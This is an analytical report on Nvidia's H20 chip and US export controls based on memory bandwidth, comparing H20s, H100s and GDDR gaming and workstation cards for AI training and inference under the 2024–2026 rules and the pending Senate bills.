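The H20's fast memory helps little in prefill. Ant's H20 server processed 16,500 input tokens a second, while the H100 server processed 52,300, or 3.2 times as many. If compute were the only limit, the H100 server would have processed 6.7 times as many. The differences between the tests may explain why the gap was smaller, as may time spent on communication, which doesn't shrink when a chip calculates faster.

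Users would notice the weakness with long prompts. LMSYS needed 43.7 seconds to process a one-million-token prompt with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, even using 32 H20s across four servers. A user would wait that long before seeing the first word of the answer. LMSYS used its 96 GB H20s for prefill and kept the 141 GB version for decode, which needs room for the KV caches.

### How many H20s replace an H100 in training?

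The number of chips a training run needs follows from a short formula:

chips = operations ÷ (seconds × peak compute × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of peak compute that the run achieves. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) uses the same formula to plan runs of 90 and 150 days.

A training run of 10²⁵ operations is about three times the size IFP gives for Tencent's model Hunyuan-Large. Finishing it in 90 days at 40% utilisation would take about 3,250 H100s or 21,700 H20s, because each H100 completes about 3.08 × 10²¹ operations in that time and each H20 about 4.6 × 10²⁰.

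Forty percent may be too high. The Brazil and Mexico plans in *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models* assume 55%, but recent measurements are much lower. *Mecellem Models* (2026) reports a median of 18.7% for training a model with four billion weights on H100s, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 21% on B300s. At 20%, the same run would take 6,500 H100s or 43,400 H20s.

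The ratio of 6.7 H20s to each H100 holds only if both chips reach the same utilisation. The H20 might reach higher utilisation, since its NVLink is as fast as the H100's but has to supply data for much less arithmetic. If the H20 reached 60% while the H100 stayed at 40%, the run would need about 14,500 H20s, or 4.5 for each H100.

China has had enough H20s for runs of this size. IFP estimated in April 2025 that about one million were already in the country and that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered another 1.3 million. It calculated the second number by dividing a reported $16 billion in orders by a price of about $12,000 per chip. By peak compute, 1.3 million H20s equal about 195,000 H100s, enough for 60 of these 90-day runs at the same time.

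IFP described the order as more than six times the size of Elon Musk's Colossus cluster at xAI, which then had 200,000 chips. That comparison is by number of chips, but Colossus used H100s, which each have more compute than an H20, so the two were about the same size by compute.

Orders are also different from deliveries. The US government blocked H20 sales in April 2025, and Nvidia wrote down $4.5 billion of inventory and purchase commitments. After the government allowed sales again, Tom's Hardware reported that Chinese firms had about 700,000 H20s on order and that China's internet regulator had told large companies to pause their purchases. By November 2026, Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H20's generation to China, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*.

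### What the sum leaves out

The H20s would use 3.8 times as much electricity as H100s for the same training run. At full power, 21,700 H20s draw 8.7 megawatts and 3,250 H100s draw 2.3 megawatts, not counting cooling and the rest of the server.

They would also need more networking. With eight chips to a server, the H20 cluster has about 2,700 servers and the H100 cluster about 400. Ant's H20 servers have four network cards each, and Ant lists eight for the H800. If H100 servers also have eight, the H20 cluster needs about 10,900 cards and the H100 cluster 3,250, plus the switches and cables to connect them. Each H20 server still has about three times as much network bandwidth per unit of compute as an H100 server, so the extra networking mainly raises the cost of the cluster and doesn't necessarily slow it down.

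Training runs are interrupted more often as a cluster grows, because one broken server can stop the whole run. If servers of both kinds break down equally often, the H20 cluster will have nearly seven times as many breakdowns. Operators therefore keep spare servers. The cluster in *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) used 60 servers for training and kept three as spares. The same proportion of spares would add about 1,100 H20s. Restarting also takes time. In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the slow period after restarts lowered average utilisation from 21% to 18%.

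The effect of parallelisation, or how the developer divides the work among chips, is the hardest to estimate. In *From Detection to Recovery*, each training step used a batch of 13,440 examples, or 28 per chip. If the same batch were divided among 6.7 times as many chips, each would get about four examples. Each chip would then do less arithmetic between exchanges of data with the others, so communication would take up a larger share of the time. A larger batch would avoid this, but beyond some size the extra examples improve the model very little.

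These costs make a 10²⁵ run on H20s more expensive but not impossible, and a company that can't buy H100s may well accept them.

### Has anyone done it?

IFP alleged in its summary that Tencent had put H20s in a facility "used to train a large model", very likely in breach of US rules. Those rules forbid using such chips in a Chinese "supercomputer", defined as a cluster with at least 200,000 TFLOPS of 32-bit compute in a limited space. IFP counts 74 TFLOPS per H20, so about 2,700 reach the limit. A cluster that size would take about two years to complete a 10²⁵ FLOP training run at 40% utilisation.

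The allegation concerns Hunyuan-Large, which has 389 billion weights and reportedly took 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train. IFP calculated that training it on fewer than 2,700 H20s would have taken four to nine months. It thought Tencent was unlikely to have waited that long and concluded that the company probably had a larger cluster.

But that reasoning assumes that Tencent trained the model on H20s, and the evidence for this is thin. In the instructions published with the model, Tencent (2024) describes a test in which full fine-tuning needed at least 32 H20s. Fine-tuning adjusts a model that already exists. Tencent doesn't name in the instructions the hardware it used for pre-training, the first and usually largest training run. It also recommends 16 "H800 or H20" chips for running the model, which suggests that it had access to H800s as well. IFP concedes in an appendix that the instructions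 cover only fine-tuning, though it also cites an independent analysis in support of its reading.

Tencent has documented that H20s can adjust all the weights of a very large model, on as few as four servers. The claim that it pre-trained Hunyuan-Large on H20s remains an allegation, as does the claim that DeepSeek trained models on them. IFP writes that DeepSeek's V3 and R1 relied mostly on H800s and H20s, but DeepSeek's report on V3, which IFP cites, describes a cluster of 2,048 H800s.

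The best evidence of pre-training on the H20 comes from Ant Group. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), by the company's Ling team, describes Ling-Plus, a model with 290 billion weights that uses 28.8 billion of them for each token. Ant pre-trained it on nine trillion tokens using five kinds of chip, labelled A to E. Device E matches the H20 almost exactly, with 147 TFLOPS, 96 GB of memory and support for 8-bit arithmetic. Device D has the compute and memory of an H100 or H800. The Ling team doesn't name either chip.

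A common rule of thumb is six training operations per token for each weight in use. By that rule, training Ling-Plus took about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a sixth as many as the run in the example above. The Ling team doesn't report how much of this work each device did. It lists the five devices in descending order of availability, with device E last, so the H20 may have contributed only a small part.

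The team also reports that cheaper hardware cut the cost of training by about 20%, from 6.35 million to 5.08 million yuan per trillion tokens. The saving may not have come from the H20. At the paper's hourly prices, device E costs 38% more than device D per unit of peak compute, while device A, with 370 TFLOPS and no 8-bit support, costs about half as much as E on the same measure. By the six-operations rule, the quoted cost on device D implies a utilisation of 21%. Device E would have to reach 36% to produce the reported saving on its own. That is possible, because a chip with so little compute is easier to keep busy, but the Ling team doesn't report device E's utilisation.

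## Where have governments set memory-bandwidth limits?

The October 2023 thresholds left out memory bandwidth, which is how Nvidia could sell the H20. The US government began to close that gap in December 2024 and has since used memory bandwidth both to block sales and to permit them. A figure like 1,400 GB/s therefore means little without the rule that sets it, since exceeding it may lead to a refusal, a licence application or just a stricter review.

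### HBM sold as a component

The first limit applied to memory rather than to AI chips. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security added HBM with a "memory bandwidth density" above 2 GB/s per square millimetre to its list of controlled goods, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS’s December 5, 2024, Chip Controls*. The density is the memory's bandwidth divided by the area of the stack, or of the package if the stack has one. Exporters need a licence to send such memory to China. The control also applies to stacks made in South Korea, because the United States claims jurisdiction over many foreign chips that depend on American technology.

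This limit separates HBM from GDDR by a wide margin. An HBM3 stack covers about 110 mm² and delivers 819 GB/s, or 7.4 GB/s per square millimetre. A GDDR7 chip in a 168 mm² package would reach only 1.1 GB/s per square millimetre, even at the standard's maximum of 192 GB/s. Because the bureau measures bandwidth per square millimetre rather than total bandwidth, a buyer can order any number of GDDR chips without exceeding the limit.

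A note to this entry exempts HBM already packaged with a logic die if the package's main function is processing. Those packages have their own entry, which in 2024 set limits based on compute and performance density. A Chinese company could therefore no longer buy the memory stacks, but it could still buy the same kind of memory inside an H20. The control hurt Huawei, which needs separate stacks for its own chips, but did not affect Nvidia's Chinese business.

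The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* also allows some exports of slower HBM, with a bandwidth density below 3.3 GB/s per square millimetre. For a 110 mm² stack, that limit is 363 GB/s, so some older HBM would fall below it but HBM3 wouldn't. The exporter must have its headquarters in the United States or a listed partner country, and its ultimate parent can't be in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

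The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) justifies the control on the grounds that advanced AI models and supercomputers need HBM's capacity and bandwidth. The harms it lists are military and intelligence uses, help for non-experts who want to build weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and mass surveillance. Most of these involve running a finished model, and the bureau didn't claim that fast memory was dangerous only, or even mainly, for training.

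### The April 2025 letter

The H20's exemption for packaged HBM lasted only a few months. Nvidia disclosed in a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission on 15 April 2025 that it now needed a licence to export the chip to China. The government had informed the company of the requirement on 9 April and said on 14 April that it would last indefinitely. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth, or a combination of the two.

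Compute didn't appear in that description at all, so another cut to the H20's arithmetic would no longer have helped.

The government's stated reason was the risk that Chinese buyers would use the chips in a supercomputer or divert them to one. That reason fits the new limit poorly, because US rules define a supercomputer by how much arithmetic it can do, and the H20 does little arithmetic for its price. A concern about AI inference would have fit a bandwidth limit better, but Nvidia didn't attribute one to the government in its filing.

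The filing contains no figures in GB/s either. On a literal reading, the threshold would be the H20's own 4,000 GB/s, and Nvidia could have escaped it by slowing the memory slightly. A *Financial Times* report from the same month points to a much lower number. According to the newspaper, Intel told Chinese customers that its chips would need a licence if they had:

- at least 1,400 GB/s of DRAM bandwidth,
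- at least 1,100 GB/s of input-output bandwidth, or
- at least 1,700 GB/s of the two combined.

These three figures later appeared in Congress. The government hasn't published its letter to Nvidia, so the link between that letter and these figures rests on a press account of what a different chipmaker told its customers. But three matching numbers are unlikely to be a coincidence. Most likely, the government sent both companies the same test and the senators' staff copied it. The 1,400 GB/s limit is about a third of the H20's bandwidth, so a slightly slower H20 would still have exceeded it.

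### Why the administration changed its mind

In July 2025 Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant H20 licences, and it granted the first ones in August. The licence requirement stayed in place, so the government could refuse applications again without writing a new rule.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, argued that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that selling it would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. He also connected the decision to a trade deal on rare-earth magnets. President Trump called the chip obsolete. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, warned that a ban would hand the Chinese market to Huawei. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had similarly argued that shutting American chipmakers out of China could benefit their Chinese competitors, Financial Express reports. Huang agreed to give the US government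 15% of the revenue from AI chip sales in China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*.

"Fourth-best" fairly describes the H20's compute but not its memory bandwidth, which is higher than the H100's and was the reason the chip needed a licence. Lutnick's argument therefore didn't address the concern behind the April letter, if that concern was about running models.

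The argument about Huawei depends on whether Chinese companies would buy fewer Huawei chips and whether Huawei would then develop more slowly, not on which specification matters. The summer's decision hardly tested this, because China's regulator told large companies to pause their orders. Nvidia reported only about $50 million of H20 sales for the quarter that ended in October 2025. Congress evidently considers the question open, since the AI OVERWATCH Act would require the Commerce Department to determine whether China would cut back its own chip programme if it could buy American chips.

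### The three-part test in Congress

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, submitted the GAIN AI Act as an amendment to the annual defence bill in September 2025. Under the U.S. Senate text, a chip counts as advanced if it meets either of two combined thresholds for TPP and performance density, or if it reaches 1,400 GB/s of DRAM bandwidth, 1,100 GB/s of interconnect bandwidth, or 1,700 GB/s of both together.

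The H20 falls outside the compute criteria, as Nvidia intended, but its memory bandwidth of 4,000 GB/s is nearly three times the limit. The H100 meets both the compute and memory-bandwidth criteria, with a TPP of 15,824 and 3,350 GB/s of memory bandwidth. Neither chip reaches the interconnect limit. Each has 900 GB/s over NVLink and 128 GB/s over PCIe, the ordinary connection to the rest of the server, counting traffic in both directions as the bureau does. The total, 1,028 GB/s, is 7% below the limit.

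The combined limit stops a designer from staying just below both of the other limits. A chip with 1,300 GB/s of memory bandwidth and 1,000 GB/s of interconnect would satisfy each limit separately, but its total of 2,300 GB/s exceeds the combined limit of 1,700. At that memory bandwidth, the chip could have just under 400 GB/s of interconnect. The bureau defines both terms in its January 2026 rule, but neither bill does, so officials would have to decide whether to count traffic in one direction or two.

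Chips over the GAIN AI Act's limit could still have been exported, but the seller would have needed a licence for most destinations outside a list of partner countries. For sales to arms-embargoed countries and some others, the seller would also have had to offer the chips to American buyers first and give them at least 15 business days to respond. It would have had to certify that it had no backlog of American orders for the same or a comparable chip, and that the sale wouldn't take up production capacity needed for American customers. The condition on production capacity might have been the harder one to meet for Nvidia's H20. Few American companies would want that chip, but Nvidia makes it from the same kind of die and memory as chips that Americans were queuing for.

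The GAIN AI Act's bandwidth test contains no explicit exemption for chips outside data centres. As written, it would have covered an RTX 5090 gaming card, which has 1,792 GB/s of memory bandwidth. Nvidia has since designed graphics cards for China with just under 1,400 GB/s.

The exemption appears in the AI OVERWATCH Act, which Banks, Warren and four other senators introduced on 30 April 2026. The Senate text keeps the same bandwidth test but excludes ordinary central processors and products "not designed or marketed for use in a data center". Only the later of the two bills can therefore safely be described as sparing gaming cards.

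### Licences for some chips, refusals for others

Under the AI OVERWATCH Act, "covered" chips would need a licence for sale to China and several other countries, and a chip's memory bandwidth alone could make it covered. At least 30 days before approving a sale, the Commerce Department would have to send Congress the application and a set of certifications. The certifications would include that the buyer doesn't and won't support China's military, intelligence or surveillance work, and that the sale won't reduce America's lead in total installed processing power, a measure of compute.

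The department would have to refuse every application for a "restricted" chip. A chip is restricted if it has a TPP of at least 21,000, or both a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 21. For chips first marketed after 1 January 2026, the thresholds drop to those of the October 2023 rule. The definition doesn't include memory bandwidth.

The table applies the bill's April text and the January 2026 rule to five data-centre chips. The figures for the MI325X come from AMD's own specifications, which list 1,307 TFLOPS at 16 bits.

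| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | AI OVERWATCH Act | January 2026 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Covered, through bandwidth alone | Below both |
| H100 | 15,824 | 3,350 | Covered | Below both |
| H200 | 15,824 | 4,800 | Covered | Below both |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Covered | Below both |
| B300 | 54,000 | 8,000 | Restricted | Above both |

The H100 and H200 narrowly avoid the restricted group. Their die measures 814 mm², which gives a performance density of about 19.4, below the limit of 21. The drafters seem to have chosen limits that leave these older chips open to licensing but exclude the Blackwell generation.

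Under this bill, fast memory brings a chip closer scrutiny but never permanently rules out a license. A hypothetical Nvidia chip with the H20's compute and die area and the B300's memory would decode text for a single user about twice as fast as an H20, by the roofline model. A future administration could still license it.

In the short term the bill would be much stricter. It would cancel every existing licence for covered chips on the day it became law. The department would then have to refuse all new applications until 14 days after it had sent Congress a national AI strategy. The bureau couldn't change the technical limits until two years after that strategy, while memory would keep getting faster. A single HBM4 stack already delivers about 2 TB/s, so almost any data-centre processor that uses one would be covered, however slowly it computes.

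### The January 2026 rule

On 15 January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security published a test that the H200 would pass. The administration wrote it while Congress was working on one that would restrict the H20. The bureau's test applies to chips with a TPP under 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth under 6,500 GB/s, and the bureau names the H200 and the MI325X as examples.

These chips still need a license under the rule. Officials used to review applications for China under a "presumption of denial", which means they refused unless there was a strong reason to approve. Now they consider each application on its merits if the exporter meets the conditions. The presumption of denial still applies to chips above either limit. It also applies to re-exports from other countries, even of an H200, because the easier review covers only shipments from the United States.

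Several conditions limit how many chips a company can export to China. The exporter must show that these sales won't delay American orders. Shipments of a chip to China and Macau also can't exceed half of what the maker has shipped to American customers for use in the United States. The bureau counts both amounts in TPP, so this cap depends on compute even where memory bandwidth helps determine which chips qualify.

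The H20 is far below both technical limits, but the quantity cap could still block nearly all exports of it to China. The cap is half of a chip's American sales, and the H20's may be close to zero because Nvidia made it for Chinese customers. A literal reading of the rule would therefore give the H200 an easier route to China than the much weaker H20, unless officials kept treating the H20 separately under the April 2025 requirement.

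The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the bureau published the rule. A manufacturer therefore can't use the strategy that produced the H20, designing a new chip just below the limits, to get the easier review.

Other conditions concern the buyer. Military users can't access the chips, even remotely, and the exporter must give the bureau a list of remote users in China and seven other places. A customer that rents out the chips must promise not to give model weights trained on them to anyone it hasn't disclosed, unless the bureau agrees. The receiving site must also control the cloud services it offers, which the bureau says include both training and inference, and a buyer who only wants to run models gets no easier treatment.

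Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, defended the change, arguing that controls should evolve with technology. Financial Express, citing Reuters, quotes him as saying that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". This repeats the previous summer's argument, but for a chip with 6.7 times the H20's compute.

### Why 1,400 and 6,500 can't be compared directly

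The two bandwidth limits differ by a factor of more than four. Both make sense as lines drawn around particular products, and neither comes from a technical finding about when memory becomes dangerous. The lower limit is far enough below the H20's bandwidth to cover that chip and any closely related one. The upper limit is 8% above the MI325X's bandwidth and 35% above the H200's. The compute limit in the January rule is even closer, at less than half a percent above the MI325X's score.

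The H20 is therefore too fast under the bills and comfortably slow under the January rule.

The bandwidth limit in the January rule also has very little effect on the chips now on sale. The B300 exceeds the compute limit, so it fails whatever its memory bandwidth. To fail on bandwidth alone, a chip would need less compute than the MI325X but faster memory, which roughly describes a specialised decode chip. The limit would matter if American companies started selling more of those, although the condition on existing sales would already exclude new ones.

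The bureau's next rule returned to a limit based on compute. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will use them to give Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule does not cover HBM sold as a component. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop companies from getting around the limits on physical shipments.

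That total equals about 758 H100s. By TPP alone, it would equal about 5,070 H20s, which together have eight times the memory bandwidth of the 758 H100s. The H20's low compute may keep it out of this rule, since the control applies to chips in the existing advanced-computing categories.

### The bills and sales in December 2026

The GAIN AI Act didn't become law. Eastland recounts in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that Nvidia led a lobbying campaign against the act, with White House support, and that Congress removed it from the defence bill in 2025.

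The AI OVERWATCH Act has advanced further. In June 2026 Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, offered a version as an amendment to the House defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) has the same bandwidth test and the same exclusion for products outside data centres. It also bars the department from issuing a licence if Congress passes a joint resolution against the sale within the 30-day notice period. Since a president can veto a joint resolution, Congress would normally need two-thirds of both chambers to stop a sale that the White House wanted.

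By mid-July, legislators had moved to add the act and two other chip-control measures to the defence bill. Beijing called the plans a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). In November the administration was commenting on the drafts without endorsing them. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the White House had added provisions on Chinese access to American chips in overseas data centres.

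On 3 December 2026, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, gave the last approval that the three measures needed to enter the final defence bill. Congress still had to pass the bill, but it had passed one every year for half a century. Eastland's sources said the measures had changed very little. However, she describes a block on Blackwell-class chips lasting at least 18 months, while the refusals in the April text have no end date. The 1,400 GB/s test has probably survived, but this cannot be confirmed until the final text is public.

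Sales had largely stopped by then. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H20 and H200) to China in the quarter ending on 25 October 2026, about 2% of its revenue. On 17 November it said it no longer shipped them and had left them out of its forecast. The company gave no reason and, as Financial Express notes, hasn't said whether the halt is permanent.

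The number of H200s that reached Chinese data centres is much less clear than the number that Washington approved. Washington approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, according to RadarOnline's *Republican Congressman Sounds Alarm Over Trump's Nvidia Chip Sales* (2026). RadarOnline is a celebrity news site, but it takes the figure from licensing records that Mast released. Approval didn't guarantee delivery, because China restricts H200 imports to encourage its companies to buy domestic processors. Reuters, as cited by Financial Express, reported that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, and that several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each.

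If Beijing let those 600,000 chips in, they would provide about three times the total peak compute of the 1.3 million H20s that Chinese companies had reportedly ordered by April 2025, but the H20s would have 1.8 times as much total memory bandwidth.

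## How much AI work can graphics cards with GDDR memory do?

Four RTX 4090s, a gaming card that Nvidia released in 2022, together have the same memory capacity and bandwidth as one H20 and more than four times its 16-bit compute. They can replace it for a model that fits in their combined memory. But they lose most of their compute advantage when they have to share a model over slow connections.

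### The cards

The RTX PRO 6000, Nvidia's top workstation card, has 96 GB of memory and 1,792 GB/s of memory bandwidth. The RTX 5090, Nvidia's top gaming card, has the same bandwidth but a third of the memory. The smaller RTX PRO 5000 comes with 48 or 72 GB, and Nvidia lists both versions at 1,344 GB/s.

| Card | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Dense 16-bit compute (TFLOPS) | Power (W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
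| RTX 4090 | 24 | 1,008 | 165 to 330 | 450 |
| RTX 5090 | 32 | 1,792 | 209.5 to 419 | 575 |
| RTX PRO 5000 | 48 or 72 | 1,344 | up to 258 | 300 |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 96 | 1,792 | up to 500 | 600 |
| H20 | 96 | 4,000 | 148 | 400 |

The gaming cards reach their higher figures only when they keep running totals at 16 bits. The figures for the two workstation cards are calculated from Nvidia's "AI TOPS" ratings, which count 4-bit operations and include the speed-up from skipping zeros. Halving the PRO 6000's 4,000 AI TOPS removes that speed-up, and dividing by four converts the result to 16 bits.

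TPP uses the higher figure, so the RTX 4090 scores about 5,300 and the RTX 5090 about 6,700, both far above the H20's 2,368. If a chip isn't designed or marketed for data centres, the October 2023 rule exempts it only when its TPP is below 4,800, so the rule restricts both gaming cards. The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* quotes an Nvidia spokesperson who complained to Reuters that the controls "cover gaming products released nearly a half a decade ago". The spokesperson was most likely referring to the RTX 4090.

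### Four RTX 4090s against one H20

Together, four RTX 4090s have 96 GB of memory, 4,032 GB/s of bandwidth and, using the lower figure for each card, 660 TFLOPS. The H20 has 96 GB, 4,000 GB/s and 148 TFLOPS. But one processor can read all of the H20's memory at full speed, while each RTX 4090 can read only its own 24 GB quickly. The operator therefore has to divide the model among the cards, and there are two common ways to do it.

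The simpler way is to give each card a quarter of the model's layers. With the 70-billion-weight model from the earlier examples, stored at 8 bits, each card holds 17.5 GB. A token passes through the first card, then the second, and so on. For a single conversation, three cards are always idle, so the group reads weights at the speed of one card and produces at most 14 tokens a second, compared with 57 for an H20. The operator can fill the idle time with other conversations, which raises total output, but each user still gets at most 14 tokens a second.

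The other way is to split every layer across all four cards. The cards then read their shares at the same time, which restores the full 4 TB/s and a limit of about 57 tokens a second. However, each card has only part of each result, and the cards must combine those parts about twice per layer, or about 160 times per token in a model with 80 layers. Each exchange moves very little data but adds a delay. If the delay were 20 microseconds, the exchanges would add 3.2 milliseconds to a step of 17.4 milliseconds, and the speed would fall to about 49 tokens a second.

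Nvidia's software makes these exchanges slower than they need to be. Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024), in *Whack-a-Chip*, explain that Nvidia reserves GPUDirect RDMA, which lets one chip read another's memory directly, for its data-centre chips. Without it, data passing between two cards has to go through the server's main memory. The restriction is in Nvidia's driver rather than the chip itself, and Gupta and colleagues report that the startup Tiny Corp published a driver for the RTX 4090 in 2024 that allows direct transfers. Even with that driver, the cards communicate over PCIe at about 64 GB/s, counting both directions, compared with 900 GB/s for the H20's NVLink.

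The slow link matters much more in prefill. Processing a 4,096-token prompt with the same model takes about 573 trillion operations. At 8 bits, the H20 needs at least 1.9 seconds for these operations and the four RTX 4090s only 0.43 seconds. But to combine results by the standard method, each card also has to send about 16 GB to its neighbours, which takes at least half a second over PCIe. If the cards can't calculate and communicate at the same time, the prompt takes about 0.94 seconds, making them about twice as fast as the H20 instead of 4.5 times as fast.

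In decode, the RTX 4090s' extra compute is nearly useless for a model of this size, because memory fills up before there are enough conversations to use it. After loading 70 GB of weights, either system has 26 GB left, enough for 39 conversations of 2,000 tokens each. By the roofline model, the H20 would produce at most 1,570 tokens a second and the RTX 4090s about 1,650. The delay from exchanging data between the cards would more than cancel that 5% lead. The RTX 4090s do better with a model that fits on a single card, because four copies can then run separately without exchanges.

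Four RTX 4090s also need 1,800 watts, compared with 400 for one H20. To match a server with eight H20s, an operator would need 32 RTX 4090s, which draw 14.4 kilowatts, and several more servers to hold them. If each card fails as often as an H20 does, the group of four will fail four times as often, because losing one card stops the whole model.

Space is also a problem, because Nvidia shapes these cards for desktop computers. The PRO 6000 workstation card uses the same type of cooler as the RTX 5090. *NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Workstation Edition 96GB*, a product page from the workstation builder Puget Systems, says this cooler makes the card unsuitable for most machines with several cards. Nvidia sells a second edition for workstations with up to four cards and a third for servers.

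Nvidia's licence for its GeForce gaming drivers has barred data-centre use since 2017, except for blockchain processing. The RTX PRO cards aren't part of the GeForce line. The GeForce restriction gives Nvidia grounds to refuse support or sue, but it doesn't physically prevent buyers from using the cards in data centres. Gupta and colleagues cite press reports that Chinese operators use RTX 3090s and 4090s for AI work.

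### When the model doesn't fit

Bandwidth on a specification sheet applies only to data already in the card's memory. If a model doesn't fit there, the server can keep the rest of it in main memory and send that part over PCIe for every token. An RTX 4090 can receive about 32 GB/s this way, one thirtieth of its memory bandwidth. Cards with the newer PCIe generation can receive about 64 GB/s.

The next table gives upper limits for one conversation with the 70-billion-weight model on a single card. These limits assume that the card reads the weights in its own memory and then waits for the rest, with no memory set aside for the KV cache. The RTX Pro 5500 is a new workstation card with 84 GB of memory and 1,398 GB/s of bandwidth.

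| Card | Tokens per second, 8-bit weights (70 GB) | Tokens per second, 4-bit weights (35 GB) |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 0.7 | 2.7 |
| RTX 5090 | 1.6 | 15 |
| RTX Pro 5500 | 20 | 40 |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 26 | 51 |
| H20 | 57 | 114 |

The RTX 5090 and the PRO 6000 have the same bandwidth, so a limit on bandwidth would cover both or neither. Yet with 8-bit weights the PRO 6000 is about 16 times as fast, because the whole model fits in its memory. All of these speeds would be lower in practice. Recasens and colleagues measured decode using 48% to 77% of read bandwidth. At that level, the PRO 6000 would produce 12 to 20 tokens a second with 8-bit weights, which is still faster than most people read.

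The largest open-weight models need many cards. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights, which take up 800 GB at 4 bits. Holding the weights alone takes 34 RTX 4090s, 25 RTX 5090s, 10 RTX Pro 5500s or 9 PRO 6000s, compared with six 141 GB H20s. The nine PRO 6000s could fit in one or two servers, but the 34 RTX 4090s would need several, and the data they exchange would have to cross a network as well as PCIe.

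Resellers in China have also offered RTX 4090s modified to hold 48 GB of memory. Two of those would match the H20's capacity but have only half its bandwidth.

### Fine-tuning and training

Training takes more memory than inference. It usually requires storing about 16 bytes for each weight: two for the weight, two for its gradient (how it should change), and 12 for the optimiser, which keeps a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages. An RTX 4090 therefore has room to train about 1.5 billion weights, and a PRO 6000 about six billion, before counting the intermediate results.

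Fine-tuning can need much less memory. A developer can freeze the original weights, store them at 4 bits and train only a small set of added ones. At 4 bits, a model with 30 billion weights takes up 15 GB, which leaves some room on a 24 GB card. This method is enough to adapt a model's style or teach it a narrow task, and it suits the academic laboratories where, according to Gupta and colleagues, the RTX 4090 is common.

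For larger jobs, developers can divide the weights, gradients and optimiser data among many cards. Gupta and colleagues warn that the resulting communication drastically slows training, and they argue that more memory per chip can matter more than faster cores. The RTX 4090 is badly balanced for such work, with about 0.4 GB/s of bandwidth to other cards per TFLOPS of compute, compared with 0.9 for the H100 and 6 for the H20.

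However, Liu's *Nvidia's Desktop Chips Become China's Fallback for AI Training* reported in December 2026, citing three people with direct knowledge, that ByteDance and other Chinese companies had found they could train AI models by connecting large numbers of Nvidia's desktop chips. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Chinese AI firms build makeshift clusters from Nvidia desktop chips*, citing the same report, adds that the card was the RTX Pro 5500 and that early tests showed it can pre-train small models.

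If those tests used that card alone, they can't have been very large, because Chinese buyers expected only a few thousand cards by the end of 2026. Reuters' sources expected early samples in December 2026 and commercial deliveries in the first quarter of 2027. Small models are also easier for these cards to handle, because each card can hold more of the model and needs to communicate less.

Compute wouldn't prevent a larger run. To be exempt from the October 2023 rule, the RTX Pro 5500 must have a TPP below 4,800, which means less than 300 TFLOPS at 16 bits. If it comes close to that limit, about 10,700 cards could complete a run of 10²⁵ operations in 90 days at 40% utilisation. The same run would take 21,700 H20s. The card's utilisation is uncertain because *NVIDIA's Beastly RTX Pro 5500 Blackwell Packs 84GB GDDR7* (Lilly, 2026) lists a PCIe connection but no NVLink. At 20% utilisation,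 the run would need about 21,400 cards, nearly the same as the number of H20s needed at 40%.

### Cards built to stay under 1,400 GB/s

The RTX Pro 5500 has a memory bandwidth of 1,398 GB/s, just under the 1,400 GB/s limit in the April 2025 restrictions and the later Senate bills. Tom's Hardware's *Gaming takes a backseat as Nvidia overhauls the RTX 5090* attributes this figure to the card's 448 data wires (the RTX 5090 has 512), each carrying 25 gigabits per second. At 28 gigabits per second, the speed of memory makers' standard GDDR7 chips, the same card would have 1,568 GB/s and exceed the limit.

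Tom's Hardware suggests that Nvidia slowed the memory to save power and reduce heat, or to protect sales of its more expensive cards. Either is possible, but neither explains why the card's memory bandwidth is 0.14% below the proposed legal limit. The card also passes the combined test, because its 1,398 GB/s of memory bandwidth and 128 GB/s over PCIe total 1,526 GB/s, and the limit is 1,700. A fast connection like the H20's NVLink would put the total over that limit.

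Nvidia had already used this memory design in the RTX 6000D, a card for China that it launched in mid-2025. That card also has 84 GB, and Tom's Hardware lists its bandwidth as 1,400 GB/s, probably rounded up from 1,398. Nvidia's gaming cards for China changed in the same way. The RTX 5090 D, released there in January 2025, kept the full 32 GB and 1,792 GB/s. The government then sent Nvidia its letter, and in August Nvidia released the card's successor, the RTX 5090 D V2, with 24 GB and 1,344 GB/s.

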